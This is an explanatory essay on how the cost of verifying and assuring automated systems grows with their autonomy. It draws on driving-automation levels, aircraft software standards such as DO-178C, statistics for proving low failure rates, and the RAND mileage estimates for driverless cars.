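# How verification and assurance costs grow as systems gain autonomy

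## What autonomy, assurance and assurance cost mean

A company can use software to pay its suppliers in two ways. The software can read each invoice and suggest a payment to a clerk, who checks it and sends the money, or it can send the money itself. The software may make the same mistakes either way, but a clerk has a chance to catch them before the money leaves. Without the clerk, the company needs better evidence that the software pays correctly, which takes money, time and expert attention to gather. The same cost arises wherever people hand decisions to machines, including in aircraft, hospitals, driverless cars and, lately, AI agents. These agents are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. Most people who work on such systems expect the cost to rise as they hand over more authority. It is harder to establish how steeply it rises, partly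 because the terms involved are imprecise.

Autonomy is the authority delegated to a system to decide and act before a human checks or approves. Payment software gains autonomy when a clerk no longer has to approve its payments, even if its capabilities stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates authority from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), similarly defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals within "delegated and bounded authority".

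Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements and the system suit the intended use. A tester might verify that payment software never pays more than the invoiced amount. The software could pass that test and still pay forged invoices, a problem that only validation would expose. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe or reliable in a stated use, together with the supporting evidence. Assurance cost is everything an organisation spends to gain and keep that confidence, including testing, review, documentation, certification, monitoring and repeat work after changes.

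Criticality is how bad the consequences of a failure would be, whoever makes the decision. A mistaken transfer of ten million dollars does the same harm whether a clerk or software makes it. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, classifies a loss of that size as catastrophic, the same category as a death, and a loss below $100,000 as negligible.

Autonomy and criticality often rise together, but a system can be high in one and low in the other. A cockpit altitude display makes no decisions, since the pilot reads it and flies the aircraft, yet a believable wrong reading can kill everyone aboard. A robot vacuum chooses its own route around the furniture with nobody watching, and its worst likely failure is leaving the carpet dirty.

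Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers separately rate how severe a software failure could be, on a four-level scale, and how much control the software has, on a five-level scale. Each combination of ratings sets a minimum amount of assurance work. Where a failure could be catastrophic, software that only informs an operator needs an analysis of its requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing. Software that acts with no chance of safe intervention also needs an analysis of its design and code. Where a failure would be negligible, both kinds of software need only safety-specific testing, so the greater control adds no work.

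The grid is a judgement about how much work is enough, not a record of what the work costs. Its scale of control also includes some other factors. A display that calls for immediate action by the operator falls into the second-highest category, "semi-autonomous", although it moves no hardware, and the definition of the top category includes complex software with interacting parallel processors. Other schemes separate the factors less. Civil aviation's design assurance levels grade software from A to E by the severity of its failure. NASA classifies its software by five factors together, including criticality, complexity, how far people depend on the system and how much the agency has invested in it, so any of the five could account for extra work on a high class.

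### Levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house AI agents by risk, traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is the one for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into jobs and sorts systems by whether a human or the system does each one. It also covers the operating domain, the range of conditions and tasks in which a system may act.

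| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over after a failure or at the domain's edge | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
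| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares planning and work with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

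Both scales rank arrangements by how much the human has handed over, but they don't measure the amount. From driving Level 2 to Level 3, the human hands over watching the road. From Level 3 to Level 4, they hand over the job of stepping in when something fails. Level 5 adds no new job and only removes the limits on where and when the system may drive. These steps have no common unit, so it is meaningless to say that Level 4 is twice Level 2. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It is reluctant even to treat the levels as a ranking, calling them nominal and denying that a higher level is better or more sophisticated. It gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, whereas a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to achieve.

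Manufacturers also assign these levels by design intent rather than by measurement. A prototype meant for Level 4 keeps that label even while a test driver sits at the wheel ready to intervene, although the driver makes an enormous difference to assurance. Level numbers are not comparable across scales. Collaboration between human and AI is level 3 on one of the published scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but level 2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

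### What makes up the cost

Assurance cost has three parts. An organisation pays a fixed cost before release, for tests, analysis, documents and any certificate. It pays a cost per decision while the system works, such as the clerk's minute on each payment or the staff who watch the logs. And it pays for re-assurance, which means repeating some or all of the work after the system, its use or its surroundings change. Over any period the total is

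F + n × v + m × r,

where F is the fixed cost, n the number of decisions, v the cost of checking and monitoring each one, m the number of changes and r the average cost of re-assurance after a change.

If the clerk's check costs 50 cents and the company makes 100,000 payments a year, human approval costs $50,000 a year. Letting the software pay without approval saves most of that sum, but F and r go up because evidence must now replace the clerk's check. At 1,000 payments a year the clerk costs only $500, and hardly any test programme would cost less. More autonomy can therefore raise one part of the cost and lower another, and the net effect depends on volume. AIAA applies the same reasoning to software that picks an airliner's cruising altitude. Certifying it is expensive, but a large civil fleet spreads the expense over many aircraft and routes. Military aircraft fly at a smaller scale,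 so the savings may not justify the expense.

Re-assurance is the cost most easily left out of a budget. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) warn in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that any change to a system can invalidate a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the software has a given property. Systems that keep learning in service are harder to re-assure, because testers must repeat old tests periodically and also predict what the system might become. In US defence work, engineers following JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) assess every proposed change, look for new hazards and update all the safety documents. Feng and colleagues propose a similar process for agents, using certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.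 A new tool or working environment could void the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

Published figures seldom cover all three parts, and they come in different units. Costs are given per line of code for aircraft software, per mile for driverless cars, per task for agent evaluations, and per release for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before others do. Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 million on assurance for a driverless shuttle with 100,000 lines of code, 50,000 test miles, 10,000 completed trips and four releases. That same spending works out to $10 a line, $20 a mile, $100 a trip or $250,000 a release. If programmers rewrite the code in half as many lines, the cost per line doubles. If the shuttle drives another 50,000 miles at little extra expense, the cost per mile nearly halves. The shuttle's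 autonomy doesn't change in either case. A reader can't usefully compare $10 a line for one system with $20 a mile for another without knowing how much each system does per line and per mile, and which parts of the cost each figure includes.

### How autonomy could raise the cost

One way autonomy raises assurance costs is by removing the person who can notice and correct a system's error before it does harm. Haugh and colleagues observe that military testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance. Autonomy takes many routine decisions away from the operator, so the system itself must reach a lower failure rate, and testers need more evidence to show that it does. Human oversight can also weaken while a person is still formally responsible for approving the system's actions. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who have lost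 interest will rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes.

But relying on a human also adds assurance costs. A Level 3 car must alert the person in the seat early enough for them to take over, and its maker needs evidence that the person will respond. The maker of a Level 4 car doesn't need that evidence, but must instead show that the car can get itself to safety without help. The level numbers don't show which of these costs more to prove.

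The operating domain may also widen. If the payment software is allowed to handle only domestic invoices from known suppliers, testers can cover most of the cases it will meet. Foreign currencies, new suppliers and disputed bills multiply those cases. SAE International treats the division of roles and the operating domain as separate in principle, but says that its levels combine them for simplicity. Companies also combine them in practice. A company that removes the clerk and adds foreign suppliers in the same month will get a single bill for testing and won't be able to tell how much of it each change caused.

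Finally, the system may run longer between checks. Feng and colleagues note that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. Each test also takes longer to run, and a failure takes longer to explain because the tester has to find the step that went wrong. According to Haugh and colleagues, the tester must also work out whether the system misread its surroundings, reasoned badly or chose the wrong action.

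### Growing faster than autonomy

The claim that assurance cost "grows faster than autonomy" has a precise meaning only if someone puts a number on autonomy. Call the number A, and write

cost = k × A^b,

where k sets the overall scale and the exponent b sets the steepness. Doubling A multiplies the cost by 2^b. If b is 1, the cost doubles too, and each unit of autonomy costs as much as the last. If b is 1.5, the cost goes up 2.8 times, and this is what growing faster than autonomy means: b above 1. If b is 0.5, the cost rises by only 41%, so it still grows, but more slowly than autonomy. A b of zero would mean no effect, and a negative b would mean that autonomy saves money on assurance. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* holds that higher levels of autonomy call for correspondingly more rigorous controls. Any b above zero could fit that, so it settles very little about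 price.

Autonomy levels cannot serve as A, because their numbers show only their order and b changes with the numbers chosen. Suppose assurance costs $1 million at level 1 and doubles with each level, reaching $16 million at level 5. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, comparing the first and last gives a b of about 1.7. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, b is exactly 1. A usable measure needs a real unit, such as the number of actions or hours of work between human checks.

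Even with a good unit, fixed costs can lower the measured slope, b. If assurance costs a fixed $100,000 plus $1,000 for each action between checks, going from 10 actions to 20 raises the total from $110,000 to $120,000. That gives a b of about 0.13, although each added action costs the same as the one before. A study that left out the fixed cost would report a b of 1 for the same system.

An agent's autonomy is hard to measure. Feng and colleagues suggest testing the agent alone, then with increasing help from a user until it passes a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. Testing an agent at the lowest level may take five rounds. The method also doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability, because an agent that fails for lack of skill and one designed to stop and ask can end up at the same level.

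The example that runs through their paper is a better model for a cost study. It keeps the agent's underlying model, tools, environment and user request the same, and changes only the user's role, from operator to observer. The paper attaches no costs to the example, but someone could. For the payment software, the equivalent would be to keep the program, the invoices, the sums at stake and the engineering team, remove the clerk's approval, and record what it costs to regain the same confidence. Real organisations rarely change one thing at a time. They tend to grant more autonomy to newer and more complex systems, often in work where failure is more serious, and poor management can raise the cost of assuring any of them. Each study of assurance cost should therefore be judged by whether it varies autonomy and holds the other factors constant.

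## The statistics of proving a low failure rate

A company that wants to take the clerk out of its payment process needs evidence about how often the software fails. Suppose it would accept one wrong payment in 100. It runs the software on n invoices and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, and the payments are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The company should make the test long enough that software with an unacceptable failure rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

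(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, n is about 3/p, a result called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule's formal statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 and applies it to safety tests of AI models. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact values of n for three failure rates at 95% confidence.

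| Success rate to show | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Each additional nine in the required success rate multiplies the number of test runs by ten. If the software makes one mistake during the test, the company needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support the 99% claim. Software that errs once in 200 payments, half the rate the company allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it must err no more than about once in 2,800 payments. A developer therefore has to build software much better than the standard or plan for a longer test.

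The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testing the same invoice 299 times reveals little about other invoices. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines near-zero failure figures published by AI developers and finds that many of the counts don't fit the formula. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A reported rate of 0% can't be used to bound the true failure rate if the number of runs is missing.

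### Deaths per hundred million miles

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with American drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, crashes in the US killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

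That is the smallest of their figures for deaths, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. It requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

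Proving that the cars are safer than people is also slow if the improvement is modest. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' true rate. The miles needed are

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ depends on the power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. For cars that are 20% safer, a test with 50% power (z₂ = 0) takes 5 billion miles, or about 225 years. A test with 80% power (z₂ = 0.842) takes 11 billion miles, or 518 years. Both numbers circulate as RAND's answer. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites 5 billion, while the summary table in Kalra and Paddock's report gives 11 billion. The larger number is the better one for planning, since a test with 50% power misses a real improvement half the time. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so showing a 5% improvement would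 take 215 billion miles.

These figures are large because fatal crashes are rare and people want cars that kill no more often than human drivers do, so they don't measure the effect of autonomy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats the acceptable failure rate as a public decision about risk that regulators should make before anyone calculates the size of the test. The decision depends mostly on criticality, or how much harm a failure could cause. An altitude display with no authority to act would need just as long a test if regulators set the same rate for it.

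### Removing the human backstop

Autonomy enters the calculation when it takes away a person who would have caught some of the errors. Let e be the machine's error rate and m the share of its errors that a supervisor misses. Harm then occurs at the rate

h = e × m.

Suppose the payments company tolerates one harmful payment in 100,000, and its clerk misses 1% of the software's errors. The software may then err once in 1,000 payments, and 2,995 clean runs are enough to show that it errs no more often. Without the clerk, the software may err only once in 100,000 payments, and the company needs about 300,000 clean runs. Both the required reliability and the number of clean runs grow 100-fold, or in general by a factor of 1/m, where m is the share of errors the clerk misses. The invoices, the software and the sums at stake are the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of autonomy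 from other things that raise cost.

So far the clerk's 1% miss rate has been assumed, but it also has to be established. Testers could plant faulty payments and see whether the clerk catches them all. To be 95% confident of both claims together, the company could test each at 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 software runs and 370 planted errors. That is still only about 1/74 of the testing that fully autonomous software needs. But if testers instead wait for the software to make 370 errors, at a rate of one per 1,000 payments, they will need about 370,000 payments, which eliminates the saving.

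Planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. A well-made forgery might get past both the software and the clerk. If the software failed on one invoice in 1,000 and the clerk independently failed on one in 100, both would fail on one in 100,000. Where nobody has shown independence, *R-BED* uses the more reliable control's failure rate as a cautious upper bound on how often both fail together. Here that bound is one invoice in 1,000, which would mean the clerk catches none of the software's errors.

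The 100-fold figure also holds only if the clerk stays equally alert as errors become rare. Suppose the software at first errs once in 100 payments and the clerk misses 1% of those errors, so one payment in 10,000 causes harm. The developer then improves the software until it errs once in 1,000 payments. If the clerk, who now seldom sees a mistake, begins to miss 10% of the errors, one payment in 10,000 still causes harm despite the tenfold improvement in the software.

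Removing a less attentive clerk also raises the evidence needed by a smaller factor. The increase is 10-fold if the clerk misses 10% of errors, but only twofold if the clerk misses half. Autonomy then seems to require less extra evidence, but only because the supervised system was more dangerous than its owners thought. The formula should use the value of m at the software's current error rate. A miss rate from early trials, when errors were common, may be far too low. How much attention fades has to be measured, so the 100-fold increase is only an example.

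Supervision can also make the machine's own error rate harder to measure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a safety monitor brakes the car and the outcome is safe, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model the traffic. The same difficulty arises when a test driver takes the wheel.

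Autonomy can also grow by lengthening the time between human checks, which adds less to the testing required. Suppose an agent takes k steps between checks, and its owner tolerates harm in one run in 1,000. The agent needs 2,995 clean runs whatever k is, and each run has k steps, so the number of steps tested is proportional to k. If the cost of testing is proportional to the number of steps, the exponent b from the previous section is 1. Suppose instead that the owner tolerates one harm per million steps. Runs of 10 steps then need a failure rate of one in 100,000, and runs of 100 steps need one in 10,000. Either way the test takes about 3 million steps, so b is zero. Sampling theory alone therefore gives no reason to expect assurance costs to grow faster than the length of unsupervised work. They would grow faster only for some other reason, such as longer runs costing more per step to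 set up and judge.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The company could run 300,000 test payments if it had to, but some aviation and nuclear requirements are so strict that no test programme could show a system meets them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure every 10 billion hours on average. With a single copy under test, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

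Butler and Finelli then looked at two possible shortcuts. The first relies on the fact that programmers normally fix each bug as they find it, so statisticians can extrapolate the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued to the required rate, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

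The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers can't confirm independence at such low rates. If a shared flaw made two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. At higher failure rates, where testers can check, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. A human supervisor is a kind of redundant version too, so the same doubt applies to any claim that multiplies a machine's error rate by a person's miss rate.

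Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each ran into limits as the requirement became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but for some real applications these still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In those cases, society could deploy the system with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement at first.

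Readers often took the paper to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any such limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt became whether those tests were realistic and detected failures correctly. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and the one for a newer reactor design needed one in a billion.

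### Counting what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores what engineers knew about a system before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of belief before testing, and update it with the results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a cautious version to RAND's problem. The assessor states only a limited belief, for instance 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

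The effect of an assessor's starting confidence is easiest to follow in odds. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target is odds of 19 to 1. Raising the odds by that factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles of driving without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must rise 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

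The saving is real only if the initial confidence is justified, and 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to assume before a car's first road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Both cost money, which should be counted with the test miles in the fixed cost of assurance. The method also requires much more driving if deaths occur. With 43 deaths recorded, the optimistic prior requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that RAND's method supports with 5 billion. Under this prior, no amount of driving can support a claim of a failure rate lower than the engineers' original goal.

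Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real hazard. If a log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to allow for the missing detail. Better records need more storage and more analysts, which adds to the cost of the assessment.

Bayesian methods also suit a gradual transfer of authority. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer deploys a system in stages and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. Exposure to harm is small at first, when confidence is low. The developer still has to gather the evidence but can earn revenue while doing so.

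### Less severe failures and harder tests

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rates sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the rates for American drivers at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Testers could show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars match those rates after 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. The 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock assume would drive those distances in about two months and one month, respectively. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

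These tests are affordable, but they measure crashes rather than deaths. A car that has fewer minor collisions might still have more fatal ones, if it handles parking well and high-speed junctions badly. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 174 reported crashes, but we can't assume the same ratio for machines, which may make different kinds of mistakes. Kaur compares this to medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about patients' survival only if it predicts survival in the population concerned. The human benchmark is also less certain for minor events. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported.

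Testers can also get more evidence from each trial by making the trials harder. Kaur compares an AI model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to get through all of them without producing harmful output, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. If a red team can make a bad model misbehave in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in only 10%, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. A real red team would have to measure its own by attacking models already known to be good or bad, because a failed campaign is evidence of a good model only if the team succeeds less often against good models than against bad ones.

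### Choosing a different standard

Young objects to the statistics behind the billions of miles. He argues that RAND, Volvo and Mobileye, a supplier of self-driving technology, all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. He uses a method suited to between zero and ten fatal crashes, and requires 95% confidence that the driverless fleet's fatal crash rate is below that of conventional cars. He finds that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would have to drive miles "only in the millions", while a fleet in Sweden would have to drive 1.9 billion because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes.

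Young and RAND arrive at different mileages mostly because they set out to prove different things. RAND's figures in the billions of miles are for measuring the death rate precisely or detecting a 20% improvement. Its figure of 275 million miles is for showing that cars are no worse than human drivers, and it does not depend on the normal distribution. Young's method halves the weight given to the observed result. With no deaths and a known human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would reduce the 275 million miles to about 211 million, which is only about a quarter less. In the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock also mention an easier standard, under which regulators would allow cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers.

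There is also a moral argument for easier standards. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes Kalra and Groves's model of American road deaths. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020 and improve with use, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. But regulators would first have to know that the early cars were 10% safer. Showing that with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method exists for telling when a car has reached a given safety threshold. The model makes a case for acting on weaker evidence, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to get strong evidence.

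### Whether an update resets the count

All of these calculations apply to a system that stays the same while it gathers evidence. Kalra and Paddock note that developers will improve their cars during a test lasting years, which may increase the miles required. Koopman (2025) goes further in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, arguing that every software update, which may come weekly, potentially invalidates the earlier experience. So does every change in the roads where the cars drive. RAND's fleet of 100 cars covers 420,000 miles in a week. If each weekly update invalidated the earlier miles, the developer would need more than 65,000 cars to drive 275 million miles between updates.

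Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from earlier driving still applies after a software update. Suppose a car had driven the 69 million miles that their optimistic prior requires before the update. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million more without a death, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new version meets the engineers' goal, only a shaky belief that it is no worse than the old one. The amount of testing an update needs therefore depends more on how well the developer can show that the change did no harm than on how much code changed.

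Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study the same car moving from winter to summer driving in one city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. They leave software changes for future work.

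## Cost records and estimates from certified aircraft software

Butler and Finelli showed that no practical test can establish that software fails only once in a billion hours. Regulators therefore judge aircraft software mainly by how its developers built and checked it. Civil developers, and many military ones, follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, finished in 2011.

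Safety engineers outside the software team first work out what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | None on safety | 0 | – |
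| D | Minor | About 25 | Requirements, and tests that the program meets them |
| C | Major | 62 | Detailed design requirements, code reviews, statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage, more independent checks |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage, still more independent checks |

In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind these objectives. At level D, developers show that the software's requirements reflect what the aircraft needs and that the finished program meets them. At level C, they also write requirements detailed enough to code from and show that the code follows them. At level B, someone other than the author must do many of the checks, such as comparing the code with the detailed requirements. At level A, developers must show the same things about the program as at level B, but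 with more confidence.

Holloway and Graydon rarely found a stated reason why each level's objectives are enough for that level. Nobody derived the 71 objectives from a failure rate, so meeting them doesn't replace the statistical evidence that testing can't provide. The number of objectives is also a poor guide to cost. Level A has only two more than level B, but one of them requires a demanding form of test coverage.

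### Three kinds of test coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and the pilot has asked for reverse thrust (B).

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests run every statement at least once. A single test with A and B both true does this. Level B also requires decision coverage, which means that every decision comes out both true and false, so the developers add a test in which the reversers stay shut. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only A false, and one with only B false.

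| Test | On the ground (A) | Pilot's request (B) | Correct result | Statement | Decision | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Deploy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | Stay shut | – | Yes | – |
| 3 | True | False | Stay shut | – | – | Yes |
| 4 | False | True | Stay shut | – | – | Yes |

If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", tests 1 and 2 would still give the correct results, and the program would pass with full decision coverage. Test 4 would expose the mistake, because the reversers would deploy in flight.

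Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of a decision with n conditions takes at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions need at least 11, compared with two for decision coverage and 1,024 for every possible combination. The number of tests required depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL) and the decision's complexity, not on the system's autonomy. A program that decides whether to deploy the thrust reversers based on two conditions needs three tests. It would need the same three if it only lit a lamp telling the pilot to deploy them, provided a wrong lamp were just as dangerous.

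### What a higher level costs

Estimates of the extra cost of a higher DAL range from about 50% to eightfold. The largest estimate comes from a 2009 report on certification costs by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. It gives the lines of code one person completes per day, based on industry experience with DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Dividing an eight-hour day by these figures gives the hours per line.

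| DAL | Lines per person per day | Hours per line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 0.7–2.7 |
| B | 8–20 | 0.4–1.0 |
| C | 15–40 | 0.2–0.5 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.1–0.3 |

A line of level A code takes about five times as much effort as a line of level D code when comparing the fastest projects at each level, and about eight times as much when comparing the slowest. But effort also varies fourfold within level A, and the fastest level A projects are faster than the slowest level B projects. The engineering consultancy Solcept attributes most of the variation within a level to complexity, with signal-processing code among the code that takes the most effort. Its own estimates are 125 to 500 hours per 1,000 lines for levels D and C, and 400 to 2,500 for levels B and A. These convert almost exactly to EUROCONTROL's daily rates, so the two sets of figures may come from the same source and shouldn't count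 as independent evidence.

*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a white paper by Hilderman for the consultancy AFuzion, gives a much smaller gap. It estimates that level D software costs 15% more than good consumer or financial software, and that level C costs 35% more than level D. Compounded, these increases make level C about 55% more expensive than that baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figure of 25% to 40% for the overall increase.

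Hilderman argues that levels B and A add little to the cost of level C. Level C already requires tests of detailed requirements, and these exercise at least 80% to 90% of the branches that level B's decision coverage must reach. A level A system has to be 100 times as reliable as a level B system, but he says the improvement must come mainly from redundant hardware, which adds a lot to the cost of the product but nothing to the software budget. AFuzion sells DO-178C training and consulting, which the paper recommends as ways to keep costs down, so it has a commercial interest in making the standard look affordable. The figures come from its own consulting work, and readers can't check them against project accounts.

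The third estimate comes from COCOMO II, a model for predicting the effort a software project will take. Its main formula is

effort = 2.94 × S^E × M₁ × M₂ × …,

where effort is in person-months, S is the size of the program in thousands of lines, E is an exponent that depends on how the project is run, and each M is a multiplier for one feature of the project. The multiplier for required reliability runs from 0.82, where a failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, where it would endanger lives. From one end to the other, effort rises by 54%.

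These estimates differ largely because they hold different factors constant. COCOMO II has separate multipliers for complexity and documentation, so its reliability multiplier shows the effect of criticality with those two held fixed. EUROCONTROL's rates compare whole projects, and level A projects tend to be more complex and better documented as well as more critical. In one level A project, planners set the multipliers at 1.26 for reliability, 1.34 for complexity and 1.23 for documentation. Together these slightly more than double the predicted effort, while reliability alone adds 26%.

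The added cost of DO-178C also depends on the baseline. Hilderman starts from a company that already plans, reviews and tests its software carefully, which leaves less for DO-178C to add. One specialist estimates that experienced teams complete up to 16 lines a day of solid embedded software that is not safety-critical. That is within EUROCONTROL's range for level B, so level B might add little cost for a company with such a team, but it would add much more for a company used to writing 60 lines a day.

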